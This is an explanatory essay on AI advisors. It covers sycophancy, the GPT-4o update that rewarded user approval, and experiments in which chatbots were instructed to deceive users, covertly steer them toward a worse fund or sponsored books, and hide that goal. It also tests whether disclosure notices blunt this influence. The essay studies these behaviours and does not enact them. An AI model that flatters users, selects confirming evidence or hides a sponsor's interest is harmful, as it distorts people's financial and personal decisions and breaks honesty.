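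The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the sycophantic AI making people more stubborn and how much from the critical AI making them more willing to apologize.

### How training can reward agreement

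If people trust an agreeable AI more and are more likely to return to it, a company that trains its model on users' reactions may get an agreeable model without intending to. In reinforcement learning, one of the last stages of training, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Accuracy can be one signal and users' approval another. In the simplest case,

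reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) If w is 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.76. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.43, so a modest change in the mix can reverse what the model learns.

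Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

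A few expert testers had warned OpenAI before the release that they thought the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI went with the users' judgment and released the update. Fund managers who pander to their clients get the same kind of encouragement, because satisfied clients can't tell them that the advice is bad.

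We can't tell from the episode how much the approval ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Other evidence suggests that approval is often not the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Models usually learn first from a huge amount of text, then from examples of good answers, and then from comparisons in which one answer is preferred to another. On three tests, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before the comparisons as after them. The comparisons, which researchers have tended to blame for sycophancy, raised it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

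The test closest to personal advice measures problems such as excessive validation and vague guidance. Most of the increase in scores on this test came while the models were learning from example answers. Scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. This suggests that developers' choice of examples matters more than users' taste for flattery.

The finding doesn't rule out user approval as a cause of sycophancy. The comparisons in these models came from fixed sets of answers, which is quite different from a stream of ratings from a product that had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Approval may also have shaped the example answers. OpenAI says that existing models write some of the examples it uses, so a new model could pick up agreeable habits that an older one learned from ratings. Training after the example stage clearly matters too. Of the three models, OLMo 3 became more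 sycophantic during that training on all three tests, while SmolLM3 became slightly or substantially less so on all three.

### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

None of this shows that people would be better off without the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether they would be, using 1,510 US adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to split money between a savings account and a share fund, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. Then some decided without advice, some chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, and some chatted with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

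The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported what they already wanted to do. If this had strengthened their initial leanings, people who leaned opposite ways would have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this divergence.

Instead, the two sides moved closer together. Without a chatbot, their decisions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap also narrowed for financial decisions. Many of the decisions had no right answer, so a narrower gap is not an improvement in itself. But when there was a right answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. This is probably because the conversations contained useful information. Someone who hears three arguments for her plan and two against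 it may not have considered the opposing arguments before.

With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it did not make people more extreme than they would have been on their own. The ordinary chatbot might also have helped more if its arguments had been more balanced. Across tasks, people moved further from their initial leanings when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, although this is only a correlation.

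Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one prompted to do the opposite, not with having no AI. Both sets of results can be right, because a sycophantic advisor can be worse than a frank one and still better than none, especially for people who have no other advisor. The studies also covered different topics. Few people have much of their self-image invested in a tax calculation, but most of us would like to hear that an argument with a relative was not our fault. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and personal conflicts.

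The experiment also casts doubt on whether users will demand ever more flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models released up to September 2026. All of them favored the user's side, but most did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and this favoritism showed no upward trend after 2024.

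This is consistent with the finding that people prefer an AI that endorses them to one that criticizes them. People may like some agreement but find a lot of it annoying, just as participants in the four-week trial liked the relationship-seeking AI most at a moderate setting. If so, developers would have a reason to avoid another update like the one OpenAI withdrew, but little reason to reduce sycophancy below the level users enjoy.

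Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the ordinary chatbot did no harm partly because people expect flattery from chatbots and discount what chatbots tell them. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. This could be because regular users have learned to discount the flattery, but they may also differ in other ways, such as being better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

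## Can users tell from experience that an AI advisor is wrong?

If regular users have learned to discount flattery, experience might also teach them which advice to ignore. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes users who gradually learn this as they run into mistakes. But people may not report their own habits accurately. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that how people say they rely on chatbots for personal questions differs from how they actually use them. A proper test has to control how often the advisor is right and observe what people do.

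### Four right answers or four wrong ones

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 two-choice puzzles, such as whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first two experiments, they got about half right, no better than guessing.

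Participants then discussed five of the puzzles with an advisor and could change each answer afterward. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Over the first four puzzles, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the share of people who switched to its answer shows how much influence it still had. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

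| Share persuaded on the fifth puzzle | Right on all four before | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure of own answer, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two rows, the advisor was right on the fifth puzzle for about half the participants. In the last two rows, participants were both confident and correct, so the advisor was always wrong on that puzzle, even if it had been right four times before.

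People who received feedback followed the advisor with the good record far more than the one with the bad record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In that case, confident participants followed the advisor that had been wrong every time slightly more often than the one with the good record (48% against 38%), though chance could easily explain that gap.

Feedback made people much better at resisting the bad advisor, but it also made them more likely to follow the good advisor into a mistake. When the good advisor was wrong, people who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had received no feedback. Believing an advisor that has always been right is reasonable, but it leaves a client with little protection against the advisor's occasional mistake.

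People also trusted the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, the AI's answer prevailed in 83% of disagreements on the first puzzle. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained.

These conditions were extreme in some ways. The researchers had told the model to persuade people and allowed it to lie, and a chatbot that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skillfully. Most participants were students with no money at stake. They might have been more careful with their own savings, although the instructions warned them that the advisor might not always be correct.

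### How well people separated good advice from bad

Both advisors argued for a wrong answer on the fifth puzzle, so subtracting the rate at which people followed the previously inaccurate advisor from the rate for the previously accurate one only measures how much an advisor's record changed its influence. The difference was 0.67 − 0.21 = 0.46 with feedback and 0.38 − 0.48 = −0.10 without it, because people knew which advisor to listen to only when they had feedback. These differences would be calibration scores, the share of correct advice followed minus the share of wrong advice followed, if the accurate advisor had been right again and people had still followed each advisor at the observed rates.

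Other parts of the experiments allow a true calibration score, because some of the advice was correct and some was wrong. These figures cover only puzzles on which the advisor disagreed with the participant:

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, participant unsure, with feedback | 76% | 82% | −0.06 |
| AI, participant confident, with feedback | 78% | 63% | 0.15 |
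| AI, participant confident, no feedback | 81% | 48% | 0.33 |
| One-line hint instead of a conversation, participant confident, no feedback | 25% | 32% | −0.07 |

The rows come from different experiments, so they don't show that feedback lowers calibration. They do suggest that people can tell good advice from bad to some extent when they feel sure of the subject, perhaps because a false argument eventually contradicts something they know. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that correct advice from the AI had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point among people who were 50% confident. This is discouraging, because people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were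 wrong.

People who noticed an advisor's errors did not necessarily become warier of it. Without feedback, participants often resisted the always-wrong advisor on the early puzzles, then followed it on the last one as readily as others followed the always-right advisor. In the second experiment, they said afterward that it had made more incorrect statements. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

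Even participants who received feedback could not tell why the advisor was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. Similarly, a client whose AI repeatedly recommends poor funds may notice the pattern but attribute it to incompetence, when the provider is earning a commission on them.

### Human advisors and flattery

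In the fourth experiment, some participants had another participant as their advisor instead of GPT-5. Across all five puzzles, including those on which the advisor agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time.

The human advisors had less influence than the AI, which did some good. On the last puzzle, people followed 65% of the human advisors' correct advice and 33% of their wrong advice, for a calibration score of 0.32. The AI's score was 0.15, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the rates are accurate, someone who disagrees with their advisor would do better with a human when advisors are right less than about 70% of the time, and better with the AI when they are right more often.

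The human advisors were strangers with no special knowledge, and in about half the conversations they had to argue against their own answers, so the results don't show that people trust machines more than human experts. The human advisors also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth. These false statements may be why a good record helped the AI (90% persuaded, against 55% with a mixed record) but made no significant difference for humans (51% against 45%). Feedback could confirm that a human had been right, but a muddled explanation would have reduced the trust gained from it.

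Jones and colleagues also had an AI label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked to success. After they accounted for other tactics, the odds of persuading someone were 1.8 times as high in conversations with flattery as in those without it. An advisor that otherwise persuades 60% of people would then persuade 73%.

This is a correlation, because nobody assigned the advisor to flatter some people and not others. A chatbot may praise people who are already starting to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the advisor's first message and accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The link became stronger, but some participants may still have been easier both to flatter and to persuade. Flattery is also not essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered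 people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles.

The experiments can't show what rapport contributed. GPT-4.5 was instructed to build rapport with everyone, so there was no comparison with a version that didn't.

### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

A user can also receive plenty of evidence and learn nothing from it if the chatbot picks evidence that fits what she already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right, if she wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

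Suppose a client wonders whether her fund manager is skilled or just lucky. A skilled manager beats the market in 9 years out of 10 and a lucky one in 5 out of 10, and she thinks the two are equally likely. In fact he is lucky. She tells a chatbot that she suspects he is skilled and asks for ten years from his long career. By Bayes's rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that he is skilled by

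chance of seeing it if he is skilled / chance of seeing it if he is lucky

A good year therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a bad year by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

If the chatbot picks years at random, she will typically see five good and five bad. The odds that her guess is right fall to 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.006 to 1, and she drops it. If the chatbot picks years that fit her guess, she will typically see nine good and one bad. The odds then rise to 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1, and she becomes 98% sure of something false, even though every year the chatbot showed her was real.

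A second client starts from the same even odds but tells the chatbot she suspects luck. It shows her five good years and five bad ones, and she becomes more than 99% sure that he is lucky. Both clients are now nearly certain, but their average belief that he is skilled is about 49%, almost where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove that across many such users, whose guesses are spread in line with the initial odds, the average does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth even though each user grows more certain.

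They tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three are even. After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence, until they had seen three. Someone who guesses "goes up by 2" learns little from 8-10-12 but a lot from 2-8-14. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose:

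| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in certainty (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions about choosing had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but they had become far less sure of themselves, which is much safer for a client about to act.

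The result for certainty is stronger than the result for finding the rule, where the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant. More people in the random group also dropped out before giving a final rating. The ordinary chatbot may have been trying to play the game helpfully rather than to please anyone. In a fifth version, the researchers told it to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically but didn't tell it how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That gives no sign that praise hid the rule, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

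Real chatbots also filter evidence less strictly than the theory assumes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave people a fair number of arguments against their leanings, and people made better decisions. But the theory does explain why asking the same chatbot for more reasons is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

### Confidence that grows with use

People can also come to trust an AI more simply by using it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Nearly half of them, chosen at random, received an AI-written plan for the second and third events. Nobody told the participants how good their plans were, but those who had seen the AI's advice became more confident in it.

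Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice also raises people's confidence in themselves. The evidence for this is weaker, because average self-confidence was the same with and without advice. With advice, however, people's confidence after the task depended less on their confidence before it. This could happen if advice raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and left unchanged, or slightly lowered, the confidence of those who started out sure. By the final event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice earlier were no more confident in themselves or in AI than the others.

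Some extra confidence in the AI was justified. People with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people without it. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan, and people who saw the advice were less likely to include them (17.9% compared with 24.7%). The gap was wider in an earlier study of 200 people, who could choose whether to see the advice. Only one step was missing in that study, and 15.2% of those who saw the advice included it, compared with 30.5% of those who didn't. A long, tidy plan seems to discourage people from asking what it leaves out, much as the Australian clients overlooked the omissions in their retirement advice.

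### Which advice can users learn from?

Jones and colleagues gave people either an immediate, authoritative answer or no answer. Most real advice falls somewhere in between, and how much a user can learn depends on what she asks about.

Recipes are the easiest AI advice to judge from experience, because the user finds out the same evening whether the dish worked. She might blame the oven for one failure, but not for five in a row. After a month of cooking from a chatbot's recipes, she should have a fair idea of how good they are.

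Someone who prepares a tax return with a chatbot's help gets feedback months later, and only about some errors. The tax authority may write to her if she claims a deduction she isn't entitled to, but it has much less reason to point out one she missed. If she hears nothing, the return may have been correct, nobody may have checked it, or she may have paid too much. She could therefore learn that the chatbot suggests too many deductions, but hardly ever that it suggests too few.

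Pension advice is a credence good, like the choice between the two index funds, so useful feedback may never arrive.

It is hard to judge a chatbot's recipes and its pension advice separately, because the same chatbot gives both. A month of good dinners is evidence about the recipes but only very weak evidence about the pension advice. A user may carry the trust over anyway, as clients do with a human advisor who opens with easy questions. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 96% of people who had seen the advisor proved right four times accepted a false answer to the fifth puzzle. Unlike recipes and pensions, those puzzles were all of a similar kind, so the advisor's record was relevant.

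A user who follows a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with her sister gets feedback within hours, but it is hard to interpret. If the chatbot advised her not to apologize and her sister stops calling, she may decide that the advice was bad or that her sister is as unreasonable as the chatbot implied. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships every day for five days. They rated it as slightly more competent and useful with each session and became more willing to take its advice, although they got no feedback in the study on whether the advice was good. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

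Following the advice and seeing how life goes may not show users whether it was wrong either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, as did more than 60% of those given high-stakes advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them, which matches the correlation in the puzzle experiments, but there was no such link for sycophancy as a whole.

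This isn't evidence of overreliance, because the advice was rarely harmful and the researchers filtered out the few messages that were. Participants may also have exaggerated how much of it they followed. But two to three weeks later, people who had received personal advice had no higher well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

An individual user would have had trouble noticing this. People who followed the advice said it had made them feel better, and they rated its value about one point higher on a 5-point scale than people who had not. The gap was the same among people who had only received hobby tips. Following almost any suggestion may help a little, or people who follow suggestions may already have been ready for a change. Either way, someone who took the chatbot's advice about her marriage and felt better three weeks later would naturally credit the advice.

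## Does it help to tell users that the advisor has something to sell?

Clients seldom discover an advisor's conflict of interest through experience. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants could not tell an advisor's honest mistakes from deliberate deception. The obvious remedy is to tell clients about the conflict before they take the advice. Few people object to disclosure because it is inexpensive, leaves the decision with the client and lets the advisor keep the commission. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain point out in *The Burden of Disclosure* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy in medicine, business, government and universities includes it.

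Disclosure protects a client only if she discounts the advice by roughly the right amount and the advisor doesn't respond by giving worse advice. Experiments with human advisors have found that either condition can fail.

### How disclosure backfired with human advisors

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), some participants estimated an unknown value, such as the money in a jar of coins, with advice from others who knew more about it. Estimators gained by being accurate, but advisors with a conflict of interest gained from a high estimate. Disclosing the conflict led advisors to exaggerate more, and estimators did not discount the advice enough.

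Suppose a jar holds $20 (these numbers are invented). An advisor with a hidden conflict of interest says it holds $24, and the client, who has no reason to be suspicious, writes down $24. An advisor who has had to disclose the conflict says $30, expecting her to discount the figure. She subtracts $4 and writes down $26. She is more skeptical but further from the truth, and would have had to subtract $6 to do as well as she did without the disclosure.

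*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why advisors give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, since advisors who expect clients to discount their advice can exaggerate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisors feel free to exaggerate more because the client has been warned. A chatbot presumably has no guilt to relieve, but if disclosure reduced sales, the company behind it could still respond strategically by instructing the model to sell more aggressively.

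The advisors in the 2005 experiment had no reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisors who did. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. But anyone can count the coins in a jar and catch a dishonest advisor. Competition should help much less with pension advice, where dishonesty is harder to detect. Disclosure rules can also improve advice, as they seem to have done in India, where agents recommended one insurance product less often once they had to disclose its commission.

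Sah and colleagues found that disclosure can also put pressure on the client. They recruited 240 people at a research truck in Pittsburgh and paired each client with an advisor. The client chose between two dice games with small prizes, mostly gift cards and snacks. Game A was better, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred it. Some advisors earned a dice roll of their own whatever the client chose, but most earned one only if the client chose game B. In one group, these conflicted advisors had to disclose this incentive in writing on the advice form. The client read the form and then chose while the advisor watched.

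| | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisors who recommended the worse game | 77% | 88% |
| Clients who chose the worse game | 42% | 76% |
| Clients who chose it after their advisor recommended it | 53% | 81% |

When advisors had no conflict, only 7% of clients chose the worse game. Clients who read the disclosure, "I get a prize if you choose B," trusted the advice less but followed it more. They felt more pressure to help the advisor and were more uncomfortable refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure sounds like a request. If they had measured only trust, the disclosure would have seemed to work.

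Some clients may have chosen game B out of generosity. It cost them about $3 and earned the advisor a roll worth about $5, based on what people in the pretest were willing to pay for the prizes. But clients who had read the disclosure were less pleased with their choice than those who had not, so many of them probably gave in reluctantly.

In further experiments, the pressure eased when someone other than the advisor made the disclosure, when the advisor or the client did not know that the other knew about the conflict, when the client could change her mind later, or when she could decide in private. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes a related fear, that turning down the advice will look like an accusation of bias. This fear persisted whether the conflict was big or small and whether the disclosure was required by law or voluntary, but it was weaker when the disclosure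 came from an outside source.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can increase trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these results would not hold in real life, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Most real advisors' intentions are less obvious. The Canadian advisors who sold expensive funds and also owned them were not lying, and a client who learned about their commissions would still have had to guess how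 wrong the advice was. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues that policy should shift from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them.

A chatbot avoids some of these problems because its user can usually decide in private and change her mind later, and she has no advisor in the room to disappoint. On this evidence, disclosure should work better with an AI advisor than with a human one.

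### A chatbot with a favorite fund

Greubel and colleagues tested disclosure with an AI advisor in their two-fund experiment, which they ran online with 2,300 investors in April and May 2026. In each of six rounds, investors received 100 units of play money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They saw the fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index, only after making this decision. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final balance, and provider B took 6 units and 3%.

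As in the invented example with two funds, the better provider depended only on the amount invested. Provider A was better for investments of 66 units or less per round, and provider B for 67 or more.

Some investors chose a provider without advice, while others first had to send at least one message to a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The researchers picked a provider at random and instructed the chatbot to steer the investor toward it subtly, without ever mentioning its commitment to that provider. The same model could have given good advice, since it identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked.

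One group of 600 investors learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. The investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which provider they had to choose for the bank to receive it. Another 600 investors chatted with a human participant who had the same incentive, and 200 chatted with someone who reported working as a financial advisor. These investors received the same kind of notice about their advisor's bonus.

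| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Untrained person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial advisor, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

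Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot with no disclosed interest raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference in either case. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since the results are consistent with the disclosure having steered up to about 9 in every 100 investors away from the worse fund.

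The notice may have failed because it left investors to infer that the chatbot's recommendation was probably the one that paid the bank. If they asked about the bonus, the chatbot was instructed to say it had no information about the exact amount or structure. The researchers also introduced the bank and its financial interest together. Some investors may have trusted a bank's chatbot more because banks know about funds, and that trust could have offset any suspicion the notice created.

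The investors also had little reason to be careful, because choosing the wrong provider cost each of them at most about 9 pence at the index's average growth. People may check the fees more closely when choosing a real pension, although real fees are also harder to compare.

Investors chose the promoted fund 87.2% of the time when the chatbot with no disclosed interest was right and 65.6% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a score of about 0.22 on the earlier calibration measure. The score was about 0.25 with the bank's chatbot, a difference well within the range of chance. If investors had ignored their advisor and chosen as well as those without advice, they would have scored 0.27. The chatbots changed many decisions but did not make investors any better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

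At these rates, an investor would gain by asking the chatbot only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time. An honest version of the model would easily exceed that rate, but a version that promoted whichever fund earned the bank more might not.

Knowing the subject offered limited protection. Investors who put in 67 units or more tended to have higher financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund without advice. Only about 48% did so after either chatbot promoted the worse fund, compared with 70.5% after an untrained person promoted it. Investors rated the bad advice slightly lower than the good advice, at about 3.75 out of 5 compared with 4.0 to 4.1. They may have noticed that something was wrong, but a difference that small would be hard for any one client to act on.

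The human advisors had less influence than the chatbots, whichever fund they promoted. The professionals came closer to matching the chatbots, but that group had only 200 investors, so the comparison is imprecise. Neither longer conversations nor a more cheerful tone explains the difference, because investors sent about as many messages to humans as to chatbots, most often just one, and the human advisors used more positive language. When another AI rated the transcripts for persuasiveness without being told who had written them, the chatbots scored 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. This difference accounted for most of the gap in influence in one analysis, but less of it in another that also adjusted for language.

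Every investor with a human advisor knew about the advisor's bonus, so the experiment can't show whether telling them helped. Any pressure these investors felt to do their advisor a favor was not enough to make the humans as influential as the chatbot. They were chatting with a stranger by text, and it is probably easier to refuse that way than with the advisor watching.

### Labels on sponsored books

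Sponsored recommendations are a more familiar conflict of interest, and AI companies have begun to introduce them. Google put ads in its AI search summaries in 2024. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites announcements showing that OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT by early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort.

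Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person to be "sponsored", so on average these were no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones.

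| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

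(The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

Moving from search to a chatbot made little difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally, but the large increase came when it tried to persuade. An answer written to sell something is therefore a much greater concern than an ad placed beside an answer.

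The warning and the labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the labeled group about two weeks after the unlabeled one, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Even a drop of about 12 points, which the margin of error allows, would leave nearly two thirds of the 34 points that persuasion added over neutral placement.

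How the chatbots described the books suggests why labels did so little. They praised sponsored books, but the choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with caveats about the unsponsored books or perfunctory descriptions of them. A "Sponsored" label draws attention to the promoted book, but much of the persuasion may come from the lukewarm descriptions of the others. The chatbots also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, much as the blogger's readers took a disclosure as a sign of expertise.

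Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. In all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels from the start, which suggests that they learned something from the fuller explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

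### A notice that halved the effect

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a much more explicit notice. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in July 2026 and assigned each one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. All participants knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

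A third of the participants saw no notice about the chatbot. Another third saw a card with the European Union's badge for AI-generated content, explaining that they were about to talk to an AI, and a reminder stayed on the screen throughout the chat. The remaining third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and had been told to hide its purpose. The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, described its method and quoted part of its instructions. Both cards stayed up for at least ten seconds before participants could continue.

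Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the full notice, so knowing the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its influence. The estimated influence fell for all 60 policies. The researchers could rule out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% said afterward that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. People don't seem to discount written messages from AI either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were, although most participants believed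 the labels.

Labels may also fail to cancel the impression that a style creates. In the financial advice experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, the effects of style and source label mostly did not interact, so a planner's style had much the same effect on ratings whatever the label. There is no sign here that an "AI" label would stop a chatbot from benefiting by writing like a planner.

### What made that notice different

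| Notice | What people knew about who stood to gain | What people knew about the chatbot's instructions | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | A campaign promoting the policy | Nothing | None of any importance |
| Bank notice | The bank, but not from which fund | Nothing | None detected |
| "Sponsored" labels and warning | The sponsors of particular books | That it would promote some books | Small drop, possibly by chance |
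| Full notice about persuasion | A campaign promoting the policy | The goal, the position, the method and the order to hide the goal | Cut by about half |

Knowing which option the advisor favors does not seem to be enough. The labels on the books gave people that information, and everyone in the policy experiment knew that a campaign was promoting the proposal. The full notice added that the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds and hide that goal. People who saw the notice were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and they mentally argued with it more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice as a whole, so they can't say which part mattered most. If it was the instruction to hide the goal, a company could drop that instruction and publish a notice that alarms people much less.

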